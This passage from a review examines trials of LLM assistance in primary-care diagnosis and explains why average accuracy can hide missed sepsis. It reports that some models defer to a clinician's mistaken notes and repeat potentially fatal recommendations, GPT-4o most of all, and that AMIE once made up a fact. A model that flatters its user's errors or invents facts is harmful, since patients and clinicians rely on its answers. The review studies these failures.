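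Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have seen the answers in training. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing which group the doctor was in.

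The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After allowing for differences between doctors and cases, the gap was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that this result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

Surprisingly, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. It scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources, although the confidence interval was wide (2 to 30).

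Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompts explain GPT-4's lead over the doctors. They had refined their prompts over several attempts, whereas 14 of the 50 doctors had used ChatGPT once or never. Doctors may also have dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The trial tested neither explanation. Thoroughness may account for some of the lead too, because the graders gave points for each piece of evidence and a model can fill in every box without running short of time.

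The same group found a clearer benefit when doctors decided how to manage a patient. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors, six of them in family medicine, worked through five cases with or without GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2) but took about two minutes longer per case.

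In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues went back to the diagnostic cases and changed how doctors worked with GPT-4. Their version of GPT-4 gave its own analysis, compared it with the doctor's and criticised both. Doctors scored 85% on average when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% when they gave their own answers first, and 75% with conventional resources alone.

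Again, nearly all the doctors (68 of 70) practised internal medicine. The same doctors scored 75% on their first answers and 82% later, so part of that improvement may reflect a second look at the case.

### A copilot that listens to the consultation

Doctors in these trials read a finished summary of the case, but a GP has to get the facts from the patient. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant that listens while the doctor questions the patient.

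Between 1 April and 20 May 2025, 13 family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated patients answered the doctors' questions and gave the results of simple examinations, but not of scans or laboratory tests. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, the doctor could see suggestions from an AI copilot, which ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and could look up Spanish clinical guidelines. The copilot showed a changing list of possible diagnoses, along with questions to ask and examinations to do.

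The doctors then submitted up to three diagnoses. These included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (2.7 to 22.6). The doctor's first choice was right in 57.0% of consultations with the copilot and 47.8% without it, but that difference could be due to chance. Consultations took about 35 seconds longer with the copilot.

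The comparison overstates the copilot's benefit because doctors without it couldn't look anything up or ask a colleague, both of which a GP can do in a real clinic. One of the three researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the copilot.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, and the benefit seemed to come from the hardest of them. The copilot raised accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases but lowered it by 7.7 points (0.6 to 16.3) in the easiest quarter.

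These figures probably exaggerate the contrast. The researchers measured a case's difficulty by how often doctors without the copilot got it wrong, but only about three of those doctors saw each case. If all three happened to get it right, the case counted as easy, and doctors with the copilot could only match them or do worse. Still, it makes sense that suggestions help least and can distract most when a doctor already knows the answer.

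Cusacovich and colleagues don't report results for serious conditions separately. The simulated patients included 31 with infections and 30 with heart or blood vessel problems, but they don't report how many patients needed urgent care or how often doctors missed those cases. The doctors also didn't have to decide where to send anyone. A doctor could therefore fail a case by naming the wrong illness but still recognise that the patient needed to go to hospital, as many of the Dutch GPs did with sepsis.

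### GPT-5.4 and questions for a specialist

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; updated 2026) includes the largest trial with a recent model. In April 2026, 101 fully qualified US generalists each wrote management plans for six cases. They included 46 doctors in internal medicine, 32 in family medicine and 21 in emergency medicine. The cases came from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, with details changed to protect the patients.

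Every doctor worked under three sets of rules, with two cases for each:

- web searches and reference works, but no AI
- a chat window with GPT-5.4
- any resource they liked, including other AI tools

The crossover design lets researchers compare each doctor's work with and without AI. Appropriate actions raised the score and harmful ones lowered it, with more weight on errors that could do more damage.

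Doctors scored higher when they had GPT-5.4 or a free choice of tools than when they had no AI. Wu and colleagues call the gains modest, and the doctors still scored below many AI systems working alone. The difference between doctors who actually used AI and those who didn't was larger, but that comparison is less reliable because the decision to use AI may have depended on the doctor's skill or the difficulty of the case.

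Many doctors made little use of the GPT-5.4 assistant. Only 72 of the 101 sent it a message, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 per case. Doctors who sent more messages did not score better.

Even when doctors used GPT-5.4, they often left out appropriate actions it had recommended. They also thought of useful actions it had missed. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors or GPT-5.4 did.

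Not every omission was necessarily a lapse in care, because many were about follow-up or advice to the patient, which a doctor might give without writing it in a plan, and the automatic grader often counted anything unstated as missing. The trial is good evidence that doctors leave useful advice unused, but it is weak evidence about whether they would ignore a warning about sepsis, because most of its cases were puzzling but not urgent.

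### Good advice that doctors don't take

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly, though in kidney medicine rather than primary care. Their trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, recruited 97 doctors, mostly French and mostly kidney specialists. Doctors in the AI group gave their own diagnoses, saw a fixed set of suggestions from GPT-5 and could then change their answers.

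In 178 cases, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected their answers in 85 of these cases (48%). The table below compares the doctors' scores with those in the two trials of GPT-4. The first two rows are scores for diagnostic reasoning, and the third is top-3 accuracy.

| | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
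| Everett and colleagues, custom GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In the kidney trial, doctors would have scored better by copying GPT-5 than by weighing its advice, but this doesn't show that copying would be sensible in a clinic. The written cases contained carefully chosen facts about a single diagnosis, whereas a GP may know that the patient always plays down pain, or may have noticed something that nobody typed into the chatbot.

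Part of the problem may be a general distrust of algorithms. Medical Economics reports that in about three quarters of studies on the subject, people overrode an algorithm's advice even after being told it was more accurate than they were. Highly trained experts, including doctors, were the most likely to do this.

### Bad advice that doctors follow

Automation bias is the opposite failure, in which people accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested for it by planting errors. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases between 20 June and 15 August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its answers critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about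 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

Half the doctors got GPT-4o's original recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with serious mistakes in three of the six cases. Doctors given the flawed version scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

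Those averages include the three cases with no planted errors. If the errors did not affect first-choice accuracy in those cases, they lowered it by about 37 points in the other three.

Automation bias may not explain all of that drop. The comparison group received good advice rather than none, so some doctors may have abandoned a right answer, while others may have been wrong anyway and missed out on help. The effect of missing out on help could be large. Bentegeac and colleagues report that in a separate trial of AI-trained doctors, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, those with an LLM scored 71.4% and those without one scored 42.6%.

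The Madrid simulation shows how much the missing comparison matters. The copilot's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and in 29 of those (57%) the doctor's first diagnosis was the same wrong one. It looks as though doctors often trusted the copilot blindly.

But the copilot also ran in the background of the other consultations, where doctors couldn't see its suggestions. It was wrong in 47 of them, and the doctor made the same mistake in 19 (40%), since difficult cases mislead both doctors and models. After adjustment, doctors who saw a wrong suggestion were 17 percentage points more likely to make the same mistake than doctors who didn't see it, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8. The copilot may therefore have misled some doctors, but the study was too small to be sure.

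Another way to separate the two effects is to record what doctors think before they see any advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 doctors in dermatology, not primary care. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an answer with sources from a system built on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and could change their mind. The researchers relied on mistakes the system made by itself rather than planting errors.

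Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In the 48 decisions where the doctor was initially right and the system was wrong, doctors gave up the right answer 17 times (35%).

The sources made a striking difference:

| Doctors who changed their answer | At least one source seemed to support the system | No source seemed to support it |
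|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, system right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, system wrong: gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When a source seemed to support the system's advice, doctors were almost as likely to follow wrong advice as correct advice. However, there were few cases of wrong advice, and the sources may not have been the only reason doctors followed it. The doctors rated the sources themselves, so those who already found an answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously.

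In the kidney trial, only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after the doctor saw a mistaken suggestion. Those 69 appear to be all the initially right answers in the AI group, including those where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor. If so, harmful changes were rare mainly because GPT-5 was usually right, and the figure doesn't show that doctors were good at resisting bad advice.

### When the doctor misleads the chatbot

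Doctors who ask for a second opinion often give their own first, which can bias the answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, testing 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. These were not primary care cases, and no real doctors took part in the main experiment. The models first analysed each case alone, then again with notes from a simulated clinician who had not thought of the right diagnosis, along with instructions to do their own analysis.

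On average, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often after reading the mistaken notes, but the effect varied widely by model. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, GPT-5's by 10.4 without extended reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 with it. Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting didn't get worse.

The simulated clinician's notes also included harmful next steps, some of which expert raters judged could lead to death. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs, compared with 25.9% for GPT-5 and 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, both at high reasoning.

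A model that is hard to talk out of a right diagnosis may also be hard to correct when it is wrong. When the simulated clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o dropped the right one 97% of the time, while the reasoning versions of GPT-5 did so only 6% to 7% of the time. But when those versions were wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, they switched to it only 26% to 28% of the time. Doctors also have trouble judging when to accept a chatbot's diagnosis and when to reject it.

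In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was meant to produce its own list of diagnoses, but seeing the doctor's list appeared to influence it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had gone first. If a GP tells a chatbot that a feverish 70-year-old probably has flu, and the chatbot then puts flu at the top of its list, it may only be repeating the GP's suggestion.

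Lopez and colleagues tested one remedy, which was to add a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's notes. This recovered most or all of the lost accuracy in the three models they tried it on. They also recommend that clinicians ask the more compliant models for a list of diagnoses before sharing anything about their own.

A doctor who sees the chatbot's list first may stop thinking independently. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study in which doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. But doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when they saw the AI's suggestions first. Deferring helps when the AI is usually right, as it was with those cases.

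A doctor can reduce both risks by writing down a diagnosis first, giving the chatbot only the facts, and then comparing the answers. The kidney and dermatology studies worked roughly this way, and accuracy rose in both. The doctor still has to decide which answer to believe when they differ.

### What this means for a serious condition

Doctors may ignore good advice and follow bad advice for the same reason, which is that they change their minds when advice looks convincing. A wrong answer can look very convincing when it comes with a source that seems relevant. The dermatology results fit this explanation well. Anything that only makes doctors trust a chatbot more will lead them to follow more of its bad advice as well as more of its good advice.

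A doctor who ignores a chatbot's correct warning misses a condition they would have missed anyway, but one who accepts its false reassurance misses a condition they had already found. Which mistake is more common depends on how well the doctor diagnoses without the chatbot.

Suppose 100 patients have the same serious condition, and a chatbot recognises it in 80% of those whose doctor misses it. Suppose also that doctors behave as they did in the dermatology study, adopting right advice 64% of the time and giving up a right answer 35% of the time when the chatbot is wrong. The results would look like this:

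| Missed by doctors alone | Chatbot's error rate when the doctor is right | Extra cases found | Cases lost | Missed with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 20% | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 30 | 20% | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The same chatbot, with a 20% error rate, helps doctors who miss 30 cases but harms those who miss 10, because the better doctors have more correct diagnoses to lose. This example combines invented numbers with rates from a skin disease quiz, so it shows how the two faults interact, not what would happen with sepsis. Nobody has measured either rate for a dangerous condition in primary care.

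Doctors could avoid the losses by using a chatbot only to add possibilities, never to rule one out. In the first two rows, the number of missed cases would then fall to about five. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the doctor treats the model's output as a list of diagnoses to check. This would lead to more tests and referrals for patients who turn out not to need them, which GPs would have to take into account because so few patients with infections have sepsis.

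A chatbot also wouldn't help a patient whose doctor sees no reason to consult it. The doctors whom Super and colleagues interviewed consulted an LLM when a case puzzled them, but a doctor who already suspects heart failure, as some of the Dutch GPs did, may not find a case of sepsis puzzling. A copilot that listens to every consultation would offer a second opinion without being asked. But it would have only the answers to the questions the doctor asks, and a doctor who is thinking about heart failure may never ask about shivering.

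## What happened when these systems were used with real patients?

In the two most informative studies so far, reviewers found no serious harm that they could attribute to the LLM, but neither study could measure how often it misses a dangerous illness. In Kenya, patients did about equally well whether or not their clinician had an LLM's help. In Boston, a chatbot interviewed 100 patients before their appointments, and the doctors watching never had to stop a conversation. Both studies excluded emergencies, and everyone in them had already decided to seek care, so the findings may not apply to someone at home deciding whether to go to hospital.

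### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial that Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Clinical officers run the consultations there. They have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, and in much of Kenya they have no senior colleague to consult.

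The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers instead of individual patients, because officers would remember the LLM's advice when they saw later patients. Fifty-two officers had a tool called AI Consult in their electronic records, and 51 used the same records without it. The tool, which ran on GPT-4o, read the notes the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a critical concern. It gave advice without being asked, and officers could ignore it.

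The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This covered return visits with the same symptoms, an unexpected need for emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, missed referral or death. Research staff phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in, and a panel of six family doctors judged the reported events.

The main analysis included 9,347 of the 9,691 enrolled patients. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the LLM and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower with the LLM (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had planned the trial to detect whether the LLM halved treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. They conclude that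 any benefit is probably modest.

Treatment failure is a broad measure that would count a missed case of meningitis the same as a cough that hadn't cleared up. Most of the failures were probably mild, since the analysis recorded 196 of them but only 31 patients who died or went into hospital.

The patients were also mostly younger than those most at risk of sepsis in the UK records. About 60% had a fever or infection, but only 136 of the 9,347 were over 55.

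### How can the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions?

The odds ratio from the raw figures is about 1.08, slightly worse with the LLM, but the adjusted ratio is 0.77. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the most likely reason is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the LLM and 24 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

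Suppose that treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker or poorer. If most patients at those clinics happen to see an officer with the LLM, the raw comparison will blame the LLM for the clinic's problems. This invented example has two clinics:

| Treatment failures | Without the LLM | With the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |
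| Clinic B | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 68 of 3,000 (2.3%) |

The LLM group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because two thirds of its patients are at the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis mostly compares patients within the same clinic, so it would favour the LLM here.

The trial's adjustment also accounted for differences between officers. If one busy officer had an unusually large number of failures, the raw total would include them all, but the statistical model would attribute some to that officer rather than to the tool.

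The estimated effect favoured the LLM at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits the explanation. This is weaker support than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

The adjusted result is the better guide because it compares similar groups. It corresponds to about five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore doesn't show that the LLM made care worse, as 2.2% against 2.0% might suggest, or prove the 23% improvement implied by 0.77.

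Any benefit could also be larger than the trial suggests, because the two groups may have been more alike than intended. Officers in both groups worked at the same clinics and could discuss cases, and a configuration error briefly gave some control-group officers access to the tool.

### Better notes and ignored warnings

Expert reviewers rated the notes from 2,000 of the consultations. Officers with the LLM had higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), their treatment plan (1.71) and the completeness of their notes (1.68). The tool cost about four US cents per patient, and the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

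But officers could copy the LLM's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. An earlier quality-improvement study of 40,000 consultations at the same clinics tested a nearly identical tool. According to Agweyu and colleagues, that study linked more complete notes and closer adherence to clinical standards with fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. The randomised trial is the stricter test, and in it the better notes did not clearly lead to better results for patients within two weeks.

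The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the LLM's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate in 42 (4.2%). In 31 of those 42, it rated the advice as only somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's decision was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Some of the unjustified decisions may have been to follow bad advice, but even if the panel objected to all 195 decisions to follow the advice fully, it also objected to at least 521 (65%) of the 805 decisions to follow it partly or not at all. Doctors in the simulated trials also left good advice unused.

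The alert review covered only cases in which the tool had raised an alarm, so it can't show how often the tool missed a dangerous illness and gave a green signal. The tool also had only the officer's notes, so it could not take a feverish patient's fast breathing into account if nobody had counted the breaths.

### A chatbot interview before the appointment

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google chatbot, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), with patients at a Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent appointment. It asked about their symptoms, summarised their answers so that they could correct any mistakes, and listed possible diagnoses to discuss with their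 doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary.

AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations. The replies became too slow, so the team switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results therefore combine two models.

The clinic's triage staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care. The researchers also excluded patients who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or didn't have a computer. Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished. Two of the others had to stop because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on record. One had a pregnancy-related problem and the other a mental health problem, and the screening had missed both.

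A doctor watched every conversation live through a shared screen. The doctor had instructions to step in if the patient or someone else was at immediate risk of harm, if the chat caused serious distress, if AMIE's advice could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. None of these things happened in the 100 completed conversations. After each conversation, the same doctor spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

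However, the supervising doctor added something on three occasions. In one case, the doctor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. In another, the doctor clarified which changes should make the patient seek emergency care. In the third, the doctor corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Neither of the first two counted as a safety stop, although recognising a possible emergency and safety-netting are the tasks that an unsupervised chatbot most needs to get right.

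### How accurate was AMIE?

Eight weeks after each appointment, a panel of doctors read the patient's records to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven conditions had included that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of 98 patients (90%). It was among the first three for 73 patients (75%) and first for 55 (56%).

These are good results for a chatbot that couldn't examine patients or read their medical records, but the final diagnoses it was scored against were not fully independent of its answers. For 52 of the 98 patients, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, and the doctor at the appointment may have read AMIE's list beforehand, which could have made the doctor more likely to agree with it. AMIE did somewhat worse on the 46 diagnoses confirmed by a test, although the difference could be due to chance.

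All ten misses also count equally in the 90% figure, so failing to list a harmless rash would lower it as much as failing to list a lung clot.

Evaluators compared AMIE's plans for tests and treatment with the doctors' plans, without knowing which were which. They found no clear difference in safety but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had an advantage because they had met the patients and had access to AMIE's interview. Neither patients nor doctors saw AMIE's plans, so nobody acted on them, and the safety finding is based on the evaluators' opinions rather than on patient outcomes.

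Doctors who had read the transcript said it helped them prepare for 33 of 44 visits. For 25 of the 44, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether those changes were for the better.

### What changed in the published version

Brodeur and colleagues released a first version of their paper in March 2026, and the study appeared in *The Lancet* in October. One of the researchers who led the study wrote Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). In interviews, patients and doctors described better-prepared and more collaborative visits, but the study had no comparison group, so it is weak support for that headline.

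Press reports of the published version give the number of patients as 98, because two of the 100 who finished the chat did not attend their appointment. One was outside Massachusetts, so the clinic had to cancel her video visit, and the other had recovered. Both saw their doctor later, and the researchers found no sign that missing the visit had harmed them.

The published version apparently also gives a fuller count of the supervisors' interventions. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that they added clinical information in five conversations and that AMIE made something up in another. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) likewise says that they corrected or added to as many as six conversations, compared with three in the March version. There were still no safety stops.

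According to Hits Radio, one doctor later rated a conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and the patient became anxious. Longer lists of possible conditions are more likely to frighten patients needlessly.

The conclusions are more cautious too. In March, Brodeur and colleagues wrote that using AMIE before urgent visits was "safe and feasible". In the published version, they say that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, similarly pointed out that the study can't settle how safe AMIE would be on its own, because a doctor supervised every conversation and then talked to the patient.

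### What can zero safety stops show?

Zero stops in 100 conversations does not mean that the true rate is zero. Let *p* be the chance that a conversation needs stopping. The chance that none of *n* conversations needs it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for *p* is the value at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05*

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295, or about 3%*

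Dividing 3 by the number of conversations approximates the upper limit, so AMIE's record is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to about three stops per 100 conversations. The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study. If AMIE had interviewed all of those patients and the rate was at the upper limit, about 43 conversations would have needed stopping.

Even that limit applies only to similar patients under similar conditions. These patients knew a doctor was watching, which may have discouraged them from arguing with AMIE or testing it.

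The calculation is not evidence that the chatbot would catch emergencies. For missed emergencies, *n* is the number of patients who had an emergency, not the number of conversations, and the triage staff had tried to remove every such patient. If they succeeded, *n* is zero and (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 1 whatever the value of *p*, so even a chatbot that misses every emergency would have had a perfect record.

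A few seriously ill patients may have been missed by the triage staff, but probably too few to test whether the chatbot catches dangerous illnesses. Suppose that one in 200 patients who pass triage has such an illness. The chance that a group of 100 includes none of them is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%, so a chatbot that misses every dangerous illness would complete a study of this size without a miss more often than not. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet studied how AMIE handles emergencies in real patients.

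### Deaths and hospital admissions in Kenya

The Kenyan trial had nearly 100 times as many patients, but serious events were still rare. Fourteen patients in the LLM group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the LLM could have done anything from cutting the odds by 70% to almost doubling them.

Independent reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the tool. With no such harms among 4,693 patients, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,570. But this assumes that reviewers can recognise harm from false reassurance. That is difficult, because an officer who sees a green signal and sends home a child with meningitis might have done the same without the signal.

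Missing patients add to the uncertainty. The researchers lost track of 61 patients in the LLM group and 29 in the control group, and people who are in hospital or have died are harder to reach by phone. If four of those 61 had suffered serious events and none of the 29 had, the LLM group would have had more serious events than the control group (18 against 17). There is no evidence that this happened, but the observed difference of three events is too small to rely on.

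Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events, and they decided not to extend theirs. A rough calculation gives a similar total. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3.7 to 2.8 serious events per 1,000 patients, a trial would need over 60,000 patients in each group, even before allowing for each officer treating many of them. A difference in missed sepsis would be harder still to detect, because missed sepsis would make up only a small part of those events. The researchers warn that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety.

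### Newer trials of chatbots that take histories

The largest of these trials with published results is from China, and it measured convenience more than safety. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of AI-assisted patient interviews, describes a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history and writes a report for a specialist. The researchers analysed 2,069 participants at two centres. Specialists spent an average of 3.14 minutes with each patient who had used PreA without help from staff, and 4.41 minutes with those who hadn't used it. Patients and their carers rated ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5 with PreA and 3.44 without.

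The control group was a weak comparison because its reports contained only the patient's age and sex. A paper questionnaire might have achieved some of the same benefit. A shorter consultation is an improvement only if the specialist doesn't miss more as a result, and neither consultation times nor satisfaction scores measure that.

Doctors also supervise other chatbots that talk to real patients. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan. A doctor must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. Low rates of harm in such systems result from both the chatbot and the supervision, which ordinary chatbots lack.

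### What can individual cases establish?

Stories about chatbots and real illness circulate widely. The technology site eWeek retells one from Reddit, in which a woman felt feverish after an operation to remove a cyst and wanted to "wait it out". Her husband typed the details into ChatGPT, which urged them to go to the emergency department as soon as possible, and she turned out to have sepsis. He said he had often asked ChatGPT about such things and its answers were normally much calmer.

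If the story is accurate, it shows that a chatbot can recognise possible sepsis from an ordinary person's description and change what a family does. The husband's remark suggests that the chatbot didn't send everyone to hospital. But this case was easier because the patient had recently had surgery, which NICE lists as a risk factor for sepsis, and a worried relative was doing the typing.

We can't tell from this story how often ChatGPT gets such cases right, or how many other people with a fever after surgery got a reassuring answer. We can't even be sure that it saved her life, since she might have changed her mind an hour later.

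Reports of harm have the same limits. A well-documented case of someone who delayed care after a chatbot's advice would show that this can happen, and it might reveal why, such as a symptom the person never mentioned or a normal result the chatbot gave too much weight. It could not show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many people asked a similar question and came to no harm. Proving that the chatbot caused the delay is also hard, since many people put off seeing a doctor without any advice.

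In KFF's poll, 16% of US adults, or more than 40 million people, had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to seek care. With that many users, there will almost certainly be stories of both remarkable rescues and terrible mistakes, whether chatbots help or harm patients on average.

The stories that reach the public are not a fair sample either. A grateful husband can post on Reddit, but when someone dies at home after a reassuring answer, the family may never find the conversation. Doctors also see a selected group. According to Pulse, England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, has warned that GPs increasingly have to start consultations by "undoing" incorrect information from AI. Those patients came to the surgery, and a GP is much less likely to hear about someone whom a chatbot persuaded to stay at home.

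Case reports would be more useful if they included the full conversation, the name of the model, the date, and what the person had planned to do before asking. Researchers could then send the same messages to the same model many times and count how often it gives the dangerous answer. They could also change one detail in the messages at a time, such as whether the headache came on suddenly, to find out which relevant details had not affected the answer.

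## Why can a high average accuracy hide missed emergencies?

Average accuracy gives every case equal weight, so it mostly reflects how well a chatbot handles common, mild complaints. A chatbot can miss half of all sepsis cases and still score about 95%. A more cautious one that misses almost none can score lower, because a needless warning to someone with a cold lowers the score as much as a missed case of sepsis. Needless warnings also do harm, so judging a chatbot only by the emergencies it catches would be no better.

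### Two tools and 20 cases of sepsis

In this invented example, 10,000 people with acute symptoms ask a tool whether to go to hospital now. Twenty have sepsis, and the other 9,980 can safely wait. Sepsis is more common here than among most adults who see a GP about an infection, but rarer than among the very oldest of these patients.

Tool A gives the right advice to 95% of the people without sepsis and to half of those with it. Tool B gives the right advice to 90% of the people without sepsis and to 95% of those with it. Every mistake about someone without sepsis is a false alarm.

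| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases missed | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| False alarms | 499 | 998 |
| Right answers | 9,491 | 9,001 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.9% | 90.0% |

Anyone choosing by accuracy would choose A. A tool that told everyone to stay at home would score even higher, at 99.8%, and miss all 20 cases. A tool that ignored the symptoms and sent a random 5% of people to hospital would score 94.8%, almost the same as A, and would catch about one case.

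A real product has had a similar problem. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested an automatic sepsis alert in two US emergency departments and found its sensitivity too low to be useful. A random alert would have had a similar specificity and a similar negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged patients who don't have the condition. Tool A's negative predictive value of 99.9% offers little reassurance, because the random tool's is 99.8%.

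### How far can a rare condition move the total?

Suppose that a test has *N* cases, that *nᵢ* of them have condition *i*, and that the tool is right in a fraction *aᵢ* of those. It gets *nᵢaᵢ* cases right for that condition. Adding up all the conditions and dividing by *N* gives the overall accuracy:

*Overall accuracy = (n₁/N) × a₁ + (n₂/N) × a₂ + …*

In words, it is the sum of each condition's share of cases times the tool's accuracy on that condition. For the two tools:

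*A: 0.998 × 0.95 + 0.002 × 0.50 = 0.9481 + 0.0010 = 0.9491*

*B: 0.998 × 0.90 + 0.002 × 0.95 = 0.8982 + 0.0019 = 0.9001*

A condition that makes up 0.2% of cases can change the overall score by at most 0.2 percentage points, even if accuracy on it rises from 0% to 100%. B is 45 points more accurate on sepsis, which raises its score by only 0.09 points, but it is 5 points less accurate on everything else, which lowers its score by 4.99 points.

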